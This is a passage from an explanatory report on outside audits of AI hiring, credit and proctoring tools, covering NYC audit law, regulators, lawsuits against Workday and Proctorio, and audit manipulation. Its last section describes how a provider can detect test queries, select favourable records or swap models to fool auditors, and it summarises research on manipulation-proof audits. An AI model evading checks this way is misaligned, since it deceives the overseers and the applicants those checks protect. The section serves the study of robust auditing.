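s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

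Both figures assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower figure also assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper figure that it selected them all. In another of DCWP's made-up examples, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, and 250 people are of unknown race or sex. The published ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, but if all 250 were Black, the true ratio could be from 0.51 to 1.27.

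Gerchick and colleagues applied these limits to the real audits and calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The share falls to 28% if the applicants whose race or sex is unknown have the same demographic mix as the others. The second figure is more realistic, though it still assumes the worst about how those applicants fared.

Even without this adjustment, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the finding by Wright and colleagues that nearly all the ratios in an earlier, smaller set of reports were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 20, and each has an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, at least one will do so 56% of the time. A good summary needs both the share of ratios below 0.8 and the share of audits containing one, because the tools look fair by the first measure and much worse by the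 second.

Some companies have nevertheless treated the audits as proof of fairness. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed", even when the auditor lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool on anything.

### Employers that publish nothing

In the study by Wright and colleagues, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The study doesn't show that the roughly 95% of employers for which students found no audit were breaking the law.

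Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use the same software, and only one would need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. If an employer's website shows no audit, the employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, might have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or might be breaking the law.

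Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't count those that don't.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audits. The fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, so a company that expects a bad result may prefer to risk the fine. If so, the published audits probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

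New York City at first did little to check whether employers were complying with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) between July 2023 and June 2025. DCWP had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, so the shortage of complaints was poor evidence that applicants had no grounds for complaint.

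DCWP agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It also has more staff, a bigger budget and a new analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Its commissioner, Sam Levine, can issue subpoenas, which could establish whether a particular employer uses a covered tool. But WilmerHale discusses that power mainly in connection with consumer protection, and Wright and colleagues say that Local Law 144 itself gives DCWP no power to start investigations, so it is uncertain how far the commissioner could use subpoenas to enforce this law.

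The City Council has meanwhile ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, in New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

### Inspections in Britain and the EU

A regulator can examine more than the figures a vendor publishes. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, audited several providers of AI recruitment tools in 2023 and 2024 and published its findings in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred candidates' sex or ethnicity from their names, and some collected far more personal information than they needed. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted nearly all of them.

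These inspections uncovered practices that applicants would have struggled to detect. Someone with a purchased account might have noticed the filters, but not how long a vendor kept the data or what else it did with them. The companies had agreed to take part, and the public report did not say which company had which problem, so employers choosing a product and rejected applicants could not act on it. The ICO was enforcing data protection law and did not establish whether the tools picked better employees.

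The EU's AI Act of 2024 will give regulators stronger powers. It classifies software for hiring, credit scoring and detecting cheating in exams as high-risk in most cases. Providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation and logs, test their systems, and manage the quality of their data. National authorities can demand the documentation and the training, validation and test data.

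They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess whether the system complies with the Act and have either already tried tests and audits based on the data and documentation or shown that these are not enough. Testing and auditing first makes sense for statistical models, because their behavior depends more on the fitted parameters than on the code. At pymetrics, for example, the adverse impact showed up in applicants' results rather than in the code.

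Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality agencies, can ask for the documentation too. If the documentation isn't enough to determine whether a system has violated someone's rights, they can ask the national authority to organize a technical test. Researchers, journalists and applicants have no such power. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

Almost none of this is useful in practice yet. The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, credit and exams. Until then, a provider doesn't have to produce most of the documents an authority would want to inspect.

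The Act's bans, in force since February 2025, include one on AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. That ban already applies to a vendor that infers nervousness from video of a candidate's face, but a vendor that infers job fit from the same video has another year before the main duties begin.

### What Mobley v. Workday has opened

People who sue can obtain records that no public audit contains. In the United States, once a case gets past its early stages, each side can compel the other to hand over relevant evidence, a process called discovery. The most important test of this approach for hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, whose defendant sells human resources software to more than 11,500 organizations.

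Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023, alleging that companies using its platform had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. In the main ruling of 2026, on June 22, Judge Rita Lin let claims of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability go ahead. She held that California law could apply even to applicants in other states seeking jobs outside California, because Workday allegedly directed its conduct from its California headquarters (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

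Lin also allowed a claim that the software penalizes signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. A correspondence study with matched work histories would not detect that bias. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would break the law, so the ruling was not a finding that Workday discriminated. Workday denies the allegations and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

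According to Sellers, court filings in the case show that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications using Workday's software. An employer can store applications in Workday and have people reject all of them, so this figure isn't a count of rejections by AI.

Workday described its software in more detail on November 10, 2026, when it asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the company's two filings, which give only its side. The dispute concerns three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the job's requirements, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built them using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

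More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim against Workday. To qualify, they must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. That may be correct, but applicants can't normally see which features an employer has switched on, which is why they want an audit and also why it is hard for them to get one through a court.

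Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data obtained in discovery don't include it, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. A court can only order a company to hand over information that was recorded. An expert might estimate ages from graduation dates on résumés, though many older applicants leave those off.

Another of Workday's arguments is weaker. The plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had switched on at least one of the features and nearly 500 that hadn't, and Workday points out that applicants report rejection or silence from both groups. But people join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected or ignored them, so their accounts would look similar even if the features greatly reduced older applicants' chances.

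A useful comparison would cover all applicants, hired or not, and test whether the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants was larger at employers with the features on than at those with them off. Employers that choose AI screening may differ in other ways, so comparing the same employer before and after it switched the features on would help. Workday may hold many of the necessary records, but an outsider would need its cooperation or a court order to get them.

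The case could therefore lead to the largest outside test of hiring software so far, or to almost no testing. If the court lets the applicants proceed as a group, they can share the cost of a statistical expert. If it doesn't, each may have to prove a separate case. Workday reasonably argues that hundreds of employers with different settings are hard to judge together, since pooling their data could create or hide a gap. But an expert could analyze each employer separately and then combine the results. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

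The public may see only part of what the experts find, because courts often let companies keep discovery material confidential and lawyers usually file the extracts that help their side.

### Claims that need less evidence of bias

To win a disparate impact case, applicants need figures on how different groups fared. Two other legal claims avoid this.

The first is a lawsuit filed in California in January 2026 against Eightfold, which sells software that scores how well applicants match a job. The plaintiffs argue that the scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 federal law that covers credit reports and background checks. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from outside sources and ranks them without telling them. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates or its customers provide.

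If the plaintiffs are right, an employer would have to tell applicants that it was getting a report and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. Applicants could also ask Eightfold for their files and dispute mistakes. None of this would require proof of discrimination. Applicants could then donate their reports to auditors, as thousands of Germans did with their Schufa scores, although the donors might again be unrepresentative.

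The second claim concerns Criteria Corporation's Emotify test, which asks job applicants to match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. On October 6, 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate the company. The ACLU (2026) alleges that the test closely resembles clinical tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people. Federal and California law generally forbid employers to ask about disabilities or require medical examinations before making a conditional job offer. The ACLU argues that Emotify probably counts as a disability question or a medical examination.

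That argument depends on the test's questions, which anyone who takes it can see. An outsider could compare them with a clinical test's questions without knowing any applicant's score. The ACLU also claims that Emotify disproportionately excludes autistic applicants. Supporting that claim would require evidence about results, and the ACLU's announcement includes no pass rates. Both claims are still allegations, but the department could look for evidence about results if it opens an investigation.

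The complaint also covers Criteria's cognitive and personality tests and its video interview and proctoring tools. The ACLU says AI in such products can work worse for disabled applicants, people with accents, and Black, Latino and Indigenous speakers.

### States take over from the federal government

Private lawsuits matter more now that the EEOC has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact claims. The agency can demand an employer's records while it investigates a complaint, but private plaintiffs usually have to persuade a judge that their claim is plausible before they can get any. This is difficult when the best evidence is in those records. An external audit could help them at this stage, because even a small perturbation study might make a claim about a particular product more plausible.

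States are partly filling the gap. Since January 1, 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). A notice could give an applicant evidence that an employer used AI. Workday says most of the people suing it over age discrimination lack that evidence. The notice wouldn't show whether the system is fair.

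California regulators are also scrutinizing AI hiring tools more closely, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). State regulations in force since October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. This could preserve some of the evidence that would be lost if the EEOC ended its own record-keeping requirement. The regulations would not affect an employer with no applicants or staff in California.

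State and local rules still depend partly on federal ones. New York City wrote its formula for the impact ratio into its own rules, so the formula would survive the repeal of the federal guidelines. But the city takes its categories of race and sex from a form that employers file with the EEOC. If the EEOC abolished the form or changed its categories, DCWP might have to rewrite its rules.

### An explanation of your own score

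In Europe, people can also ask how a company scored them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people special protection when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them, including a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Credit agencies seemed to fall outside this right because they supplied a score and left the decision to a bank, which couldn't explain the score. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in a case about Schufa, that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The right can therefore apply to the agency, but only if the bank relies heavily on the score, so a customer may have to find out how much weight it carried. New York job seekers face a similar difficulty.

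In February 2025 the same court said what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, which of her personal data the check had used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

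Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, but the court held that a company can't simply refuse disclosure on that ground. The company must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the scored person may see.

An explanation of how different data would change someone's score is much like the result of a perturbation study that the company ran on its own system. A single explanation can reveal an obvious mistake, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. It concerns only one person, though, so it can't show whether the system treats groups differently.

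Scored people could learn more by pooling the explanations they receive. If a score were a weighted sum of 12 numbers, 13 people with sufficiently different records could, in principle, work out every weight and the constant from their data and scores. Relying on volunteers wouldn't bias the result, because the same formula would apply to everyone. Real models are often more complicated, and auditors would need far more people to reconstruct one whose factors interact. The method would fail if the company rounded its scores heavily or updated the model while people were collecting their data.

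Even with the complete formula, nobody could check whether the score was accurate without repayment records. The explanation might also be wrong. A single customer has no way to test it, but a regulator could change the stated factors and run the model again.

### Giving researchers a right to the data

The most informative data on hiring software came from pymetrics, which shared them voluntarily, but only until the end of 2025. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers create new ways to do independent research that don't depend on a vendor's consent.

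The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, offers a model for giving outside researchers access to company data. A researcher at a research organization applies to a national regulator, discloses who is funding the work, and shows that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The project must examine a systemic risk, such as a threat to fundamental rights, or ways to reduce one. If the regulator approves, the platform has to provide the data. Researchers have been able to apply since October 2025.

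The Act covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. LinkedIn is one of them, so a researcher could perhaps request data on how it ranks job seekers. The Act does not cover Pymetrics, Workday's screening features or most proctoring software, and extending the right to them would take new legislation.

A similar law for scoring systems could give one team access to both the code and the applicants' results. At pymetrics, separate teams saw these. A team with both could test whether a different model would have avoided the adverse impact. The law could also require vendors to supply data from every customer, so that they could not supply only favorable cases.

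The privacy risk remains even if the vendor removes names. In the pymetrics data, the average position received 2,404 applications, and 3.6% of all applicants said they were Black. A typical position might therefore have about 87 applications from Black applicants. Splitting these by sex and by month of application over a year would leave groups of three or four people. A colleague who knew when someone had applied could perhaps identify that person's record and learn that the software had rejected them.

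Researchers could analyze the records in a secure facility and publish only totals for larger groups. That would lower the risk but also hide results for the smallest groups, which New York's published audits already tend to omit.

A legal right to data would not fill in missing data, such as the race of most pymetrics applicants. If only vendors that record race could be found to have a racial gap, some would stop recording it. A law on access would also need to require that applicants be asked their race, though they could still decline to answer.

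Vendors would also object that researchers might leak their trade secrets, or that applicants who learned what the software rewards would game it. The Digital Services Act lets a platform ask the regulator to change a request that would seriously endanger security or confidential information, but the platform must propose another way to provide suitable data. A hiring vendor could, for instance, let researchers submit test cases to a model on its servers. The vendor would keep control of the model, but it could also watch every test the researchers ran unless the rules forbade this.

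## How do vendors resist or limit outside audits?

A vendor can usually prevent outsiders from testing its software without going to court. In the fall of 2020, however, Proctorio used copyright notices to remove a student's posts about its proctoring software and sued a university employee who had shared links to its training videos. The lawsuit lasted more than five years.

### Keeping testers out

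The simplest way for a vendor to block an audit is to refuse to sell the tester an account. The New York University team could subscribe to Humantic AI and Crystal, but pymetrics built each model around a client's own employees, so an outsider could hardly test one without the company's help. A vendor can also close an existing account. Humantic AI offered to collaborate when it discovered its auditors, but it could presumably have canceled their subscription instead.

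Vendors can also limit audits through their terms of use. The ACLU's *Sandvig v. Barr* lists activities that websites commonly forbid, including giving false information, creating multiple accounts and recording what the site displays. A sock-puppet audit normally involves all three.

Vendors that give outsiders access often demand confidentiality. According to Brookings, HireVue required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading ORCAA's report. Bommasani and colleagues got their pymetrics data under an agreement that made their university liable for any claims arising from its use of the data. A journalist or small campaign group might be unable to take on that risk.

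Vendors can also withhold information by claiming it is a trade secret. The EU ruling in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case limits that defense when people ask about their own scores, but it doesn't give researchers studying hiring software a right to the information.

### Is it a crime to break a website's terms?

American researchers who broke a website's terms once risked criminal prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to exceed one's authorized access to a computer, and on a broad reading, breaking a site's terms counted as doing so.

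Christian Sandvig, who had warned in 2014 that sock puppets could cause legal trouble, challenged this reading in court. His fellow plaintiffs included Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who later audited pymetrics. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Sandvig v. Barr*, they planned to give job sites false information to test for discrimination by race and gender.

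In 2018 the judge ruled that the CFAA allowed most of the plaintiffs' plans but prohibited fictitious accounts on job sites. Two years later he decided that breaking a consumer website's terms was not by itself a crime under the act, and dismissed the case as moot. ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr* calls the ruling a victory but notes that it was only one judge's opinion. The ruling also concerned consumer websites, which may not include hiring software sold to employers.

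In 2021, the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in the case of a police officer who had searched a police database for a private purpose. Under the decision, summarized in Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), people who are allowed to obtain information from a computer don't violate the act by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. The court's "gates-up-or-down" test, quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*, depends on whether a person can enter a part of the system. The court worried that the broader reading would make criminals of millions of people who break computer-use policies.

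Under this test, a researcher who buys an account and uploads invented résumés has probably gone through an open gate, even if the terms forbid it, but one who gets into another customer's files has not. The law firm Cooley pointed out soon after the decision that it was unclear whether a technical block or a cease-and-desist letter closes a gate. This matters to auditors because a vendor that discovers a test can easily block the tester's IP address or send a letter. Returning under another name would then be riskier than the original test.

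The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reads the decision as making it hard for a company to word its terms so that breaching them is a crime. But the company can still sue for breach of contract, and DisputeSoft notes that the *Sandvig* court expected website owners to have this option.

To win a breach-of-contract suit, the vendor would have to show that the tester had agreed to its terms. To get more than token damages, it would generally also have to show that the breach caused a loss, and processing a few hundred invented résumés on a paid account costs a vendor very little. But the threat of a lawsuit can deter a tester even when the vendor would probably lose, because the tester would still have to pay a lawyer.

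### Copyright notices against Erik Johnson

Erik Johnson was a computer engineering student at Miami University in Ohio, where some instructors used Proctorio. Installing the software saved several files to his computer, and he read them. On September 7, 2020, he criticized the company in tweets that linked to excerpts from the files. His side of the story is in *Johnson v. Proctorio* (2021), the complaint that EFF's lawyers later filed for him.

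One excerpt listed the behaviors that the software apparently used to calculate a student's suspicion level, including eye movement, which the complaint says Proctorio had denied tracking. Another listed 20 reasons the software might end an exam. Johnson also posted a still from a tutorial video that showed where instructors could view images of a student's room.

Mike Olsen, Proctorio's chief executive, told Johnson the same day to take the excerpts down. Olsen said the excerpts broke the terms of service and undermined "the integrity of the test-taking process", but didn't mention copyright. Johnson replied that he didn't think he had agreed to any terms before opening the files. Two days later, according to the complaint, Proctorio asked the university to have him remove the links, and the university declined.

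Proctorio then used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Under this law, a website avoids liability for its users' copyright infringement if it promptly removes material that a copyright owner complains about. No judge reviews the complaint before the site removes the material. The user can send a counternotice, and the site normally restores the material after about two weeks unless the owner sues.

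| Site | What it removed | Removed | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastebin | Three code excerpts | September 28 | Still missing in April 2021 |
| Twitter | Three tweets linking to them | By October 19 | November 5 |
| GitHub | Excerpts that Johnson had reposted | November 23 | About December 9 |
| Twitter | The same three tweets, a fourth tweet and the video still | By November 29 | January 15, 2021 |

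The three tweets were offline for at least nine weeks in total. Proctorio accused Johnson of "reverse engineering and unauthorized hacking" in its notice to GitHub, although he said anyone who installed the software could read the files.

Johnson sued in April 2021, asking a federal court to rule that his posts were fair use, the copyright exception that lets people copy parts of a work for purposes such as criticism. Courts consider why someone copied the material, what kind of work it came from, how much they copied, and whether the copy harms the market for the original. EFF argued that Johnson had probably posted less than 0.1% of the code and that nobody could use the excerpts as a substitute for the product. A harsh book review can also reduce sales, but it doesn't replace the book. The argument seems strong, but the court never ruled on it.

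Proctorio countersued, accusing Johnson of harming its reputation and business. About a year after Johnson filed his lawsuit, both sides dropped their claims. EFF called the settlement a victory and said the tweets would stay up. In a joint statement in Proctorio's *Legal Update*, Johnson accepted that some of his comments were imprecise and lacked context. For example, the statement says the software collects data only during tests.

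The two sides also settled a dispute about access. The day after his first tweets, Johnson found that Proctorio had blocked his internet address, and he had to ask for special arrangements to take exams. He said in the joint statement that he later learned his investigation had triggered the ban automatically, and that the company had soon offered to lift it. The ban may not have been retaliation, but it meant that a student could lose access to his exams by investigating the software. Johnson also said a professor had told him he would probably lose out on a job in the university's IT security department because of the dispute.

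### The lawsuit against Ian Linkletter

In June 2020 Ian Linkletter, a learning technology specialist at the University of British Columbia, began criticizing Proctorio over its treatment of a student who had called its helpline during an exam. That August he set up a test course with himself as the instructor, which gave him access to Proctorio's help center. He then tweeted links to seven of the company's instructional videos. The videos were unlisted on YouTube, so only people with the links could watch them. According to EFF, they described functions such as "Abnormal Head Movement" and "Record Room".

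Proctorio disabled the links and sued Linkletter on September 1, 2020, for breach of confidence and copyright infringement. The next day, without notifying him, it obtained an injunction that barred him from sharing material from its instructor pages. He asked the court to dismiss the case under a British Columbia law against lawsuits that unduly restrict speech on matters of public interest.

The first judge dismissed two minor claims and narrowed the injunction but let the rest of the case continue. The province's Court of Appeal unanimously agreed in *Linkletter v. Proctorio, Incorporated* (Fenlon, 2023). Linkletter argued that most of the information was already public. The courts accepted that much of it was, but only in scattered form, and nobody disputed that the links were confidential. The evidence conflicted on whether he had accepted Proctorio's terms. However, he had urged others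 to sign on as instructors using "a computer you can torch", which suggested that he knew the company wanted to keep the videos private.

The first judge found that Proctorio had shown only a theoretical risk that the videos would help students cheat or help competitors copy the product. But he thought Linkletter could have made his criticisms without sharing the links, and he rejected the claim that Proctorio was suing to silence legitimate criticism. Fenlon wrote that there was "relatively little weight on either side". The courts were deciding only whether the case could continue, so they did not decide whether Linkletter had broken the law.

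Proctorio's law firm, Fasken, says in *Proctorio asserts legal claim to protect confidential and copyrighted content* (2024) that he tweeted screenshots of confidential training materials. The judgment instead describes seven links and one screenshot, which showed that the links no longer worked.

In January 2024, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal by Ian Linkletter and ordered him to pay costs (*Ian Linkletter v. Proctorio, Incorporated*). The case ended in a confidential settlement, and both sides said that no money had changed hands (Friesen, 2025, *Former UBC employee and exam monitoring software company settle lawsuit*). Linkletter, who had left UBC by then, said he felt he had won his life back.

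He still had to pay for his defense. Downes (2020), in *Stand Against Proctorio's SLAPP*, reports that supporters gave more than $20,000 within a couple of days. At an assumed $400 an hour, $20,000 would buy 50 hours of a lawyer's time, and the case went through two courts before the attempt to reach a third.

Linkletter (2023), in *Stand Against Proctorio's SLAPP*, predicted that professionals and scholars would become less willing to share what they know. That is plausible but hard to measure, because people who decide not to publish seldom say so. Neither man had run a controlled test of the software. An auditor who bought an account and published only results would have given Proctorio less basis for its claims, which concerned copied code and shared videos, but might still reasonably worry about being sued.

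### When secrecy is reasonable

Vendors worry that people will game a system once they know how it works. If a résumé scorer gives ten extra points for the word "stakeholder", publishing that fact would soon make the word useless as a signal. It would also show that the score was poor to begin with, since a typing test still works when everyone knows what it measures. The worry is more serious for software that detects cheating, because students could use a list of what it flags to avoid being caught. An auditor with a purchased account could publish how often the software makes mistakes, and which groups they affect, but hold back the exact triggers until the vendor had changed them.

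Protecting applicants' data is a good reason to withhold records, but it doesn't justify forbidding every test. Auditors can use invented applicants, who have no privacy to protect, or volunteers who consent, as the students in the New York University audit did. An auditor who needs real applicants' results could send code for the vendor to run on its own computers and receive only totals in return. The auditor would need a way to check that the vendor had run the code on the complete data.

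Outsiders also misread products they see only in part. Johnson had criticized an error message as disrespectful to students, but the joint statement describes it as an old message that the software no longer used. Finding text in a program's files therefore doesn't prove that the program uses it, and the same caution applies to the entry for eye movement. A tester with a working instructor account, the documentation and someone to answer questions would make fewer such mistakes. The vendor could catch others if it saw a draft before publication but had no power to block it.

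Vendors can reasonably worry that showing an auditor their code or model will expose it to competitors. Brookings argues that auditors need direct access to some combination of data, code and models, but that none of it has to become public. A confidentiality agreement would address this concern, provided that it covers the code and not the findings. It is harder to stop a competitor from buying an account, scoring thousands of résumés and training an imitation on the results. A vendor could limit submissions per account and raise the limit for named researchers.

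### The penalty for openness

Sharing data may hurt even a vendor with nothing to hide. Pymetrics gave researchers four years of results, and the coverage in 2026 was about racial disparities in its product. Bommasani and colleagues had no data from any other vendor and knew of no workable way to get it. Only pymetrics got the headlines, though it may be better or worse than its competitors. The researchers' worry that other vendors will now share less seems justified.

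In theory, competition should push vendors to disclose their results. Suppose three vendors have impact ratios of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70, and buyers know only that the average is 0.83. The best vendor gains by publishing its figure. Buyers then know that the other two average 0.775, so the second vendor gains by publishing its figure too, and buyers can work out that the third is the worst.

This works only if buyers think less of vendors that stay silent, and there is little sign that they do. Brookings points out that all of these vendors claim their models are unbiased, that the harm falls on individuals and is hard to identify, and that a company won't fail because its algorithm discriminates. The employer also avoids most of the harm from wrongly rejecting an applicant, and may never learn of the mistake.

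A thorough audit is also likely to find something wrong with even a fairly good product. If a vendor serves 700 positions and 1% of them have adverse impact, an auditor with enough data will find about seven, while a competitor that has published nothing can advertise a clean record.

Requiring the same audit of every vendor would remove most of this penalty. Ajunwa (2021), in *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems*, argues that employers already have a duty under US employment law to avoid practices that limit equal opportunity, so those that choose to use hiring algorithms must audit them regularly. She also proposes requirements to keep the records these audits need. If courts accepted this argument, employers would need vendors that allow audits, and vendors that refused would start to lose sales.

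Large customers could protect some outside audits by contract, without waiting for the courts. EFF reports that Proctorio accused Linkletter of breaking its confidentiality agreement with UBC. A university negotiating such an agreement could insist on an exception that lets its staff and students test the software and publish what they find.

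## Can a system behave differently when it is being tested?

A vendor that can't stop an outside test may still be able to influence its result. Auditors infer how a system treats everyone from how it treats a sample. If a fault affects a share q of inputs, the chance that n random queries all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

An auditor who sends 300 queries has about a 5% chance of missing a fault that occurs in 1% of cases. If the fault occurs in 0.1% of cases, the auditor needs about 3,000 queries to have the same chance of finding it.

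The formula works only if the test inputs resemble real ones and the system treats them the same way. Suppose the vendor recognizes 90% of the test queries and ensures they get correct answers. The 1% fault then appears in only 0.1% of the answers, and a 300-query audit has a 74% chance of missing it. An auditor who doesn't know this would still report a 5% risk of missing the fault.

### How a test can mislead

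The product may change between the audit and its use. Talenteria's product changes about once a month. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study of political polarization on Facebook, during which the site's algorithm changed without notice.

A vendor that chooses which records an auditor sees can mislead the auditor even if every record is genuine. Suppose its system passed 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. The vendor could hand over 500 records for each sex, with 250 passes in each set, and the sample would show no gap.

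The audited version may also differ from the deployed one. For example, Pymetrics' live demonstration to its auditors could show only what the software did that day.

Finally, the system or its owner may detect the test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Godinot and colleagues describe a more recent case, which Reuters reported in 2025. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches, and deleted what it found. This removed some scam advertisements, but it also made the remaining problem look smaller than it was.

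None of the audits of hiring, credit or proctoring software described so far caught a vendor changing how its system behaved during a test. But Humantic AI had the opportunity to do so, because it identified its auditors within a week.

### Estimates that survive a change of model

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, looked for estimates that stay correct even if a company replaces its model after the audit. They assume that the new model must repeat the old one's answers to the auditor's questions, because the auditor could ask them again. They measure fairness by the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' rates of favorable decisions. An estimate μ̂ is manipulation-proof, with a margin of error ε, if

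|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε

for every model h that the company might use and that agrees with the recorded answers, where μ(h) is that model's gap. The auditor has to know what class of model the company uses, such as linear models, and how applicants' characteristics are distributed.

Random sampling doesn't meet this standard. Suppose 200 women apply, and the auditor tests the system on a random 100 of them. The system passes 50, so the auditor estimates a pass rate of 50%, which may be accurate that day. But the company could then install a model that gives those 100 women the same results and rejects the other 100, which would cut the women's pass rate to 25%.

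Knowing the class of model can prevent this. If the auditor knows that the system passes every woman above some cutoff on a known test score, eight questions are enough to find the cutoff among 200 women, because each question halves the remaining possibilities. Any other cutoff that fits the eight answers would pass and fail the same women. Yan and Zhang found a method that needs the fewest questions in the worst case among methods that don't use randomness. It takes too much computation for realistic models, so they also designed a practical randomized version.

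Most vendors use more flexible models than a single cutoff. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) that if a class of models can fit any pattern of decisions, no way of choosing questions gives better protection than random sampling. Two models that give the auditor the same answers can then have gaps between the groups that differ by as much as 2 − (a + b), where a and b are the shares of the two groups that the auditor asks about. If the auditor asks about 10% of each group, the gaps can still differ by up to 1.8, out of a maximum of 2.

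The same team tested four types of model on three datasets and found that more flexible models left more room for manipulation. Linear models left little room on the two larger datasets. But on the third, which covered only 395 students, even simple models could fit the data well enough to be hard to audit.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much manipulation a limited audit has to leave possible. Let N be the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if the company reversed them, meaning those it rejected in the favored group and those it accepted in the other. An auditor who checks B people can't rule out an increase in the gap of at least

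(N − B) / s,

where s is the size of the larger group. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the system passes 600 in the favored group and 500 in the other. N is then 400 + 500, or 900. After 300 checks, the company could still widen the gap by 60 percentage points, from 10 to 70. The same number of random queries would probably reveal an ordinary fault in 1% of cases.

These worst cases assume that the company can use any model and wants the widest possible gap. A lender that chose borrowers this way would lose a lot of money, so the results are better evidence that an audit can't certify a future model than that vendors are likely to do this.

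Requiring a vendor to keep its old answers also restricts honest improvements. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) argue that Yan and Zhang's method uses enough queries to reconstruct the model, so a vendor that must keep every answer can hardly change the model. They propose that the vendor declare the class of models it plans to use next, and that the auditor identify models in that class with the same gap as the current one. The auditor can always do this for a finite class, but not for every infinite one. The proposal also relies on the vendor to deploy one of the approved models.

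### Knowing some of the right answers

An auditor who suspects a vendor is altering its answers can compare them with independent evidence. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor holds a set of cases with known outcomes and flags the vendor if its answers contain more errors than a good model should make. The outcomes have to stay secret, because a vendor that knows what the auditor expects can choose answers that look both fair and accurate.

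The team simulated such audits on census data about employment and on photographs of celebrities. Manipulation could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Increasing the number of queries to as many as 5,000 removed the room for manipulation in only one of the four cases shown, predicting whether someone in a photograph was smiling. Good models make few mistakes on that easy task, so altered answers stand out more than they do on harder tasks, where they look like ordinary errors.

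This makes the method unpromising for much hiring software. Job performance is hard to predict, and personality has no definitive right answers to compare predictions with.

### Getting more from each query

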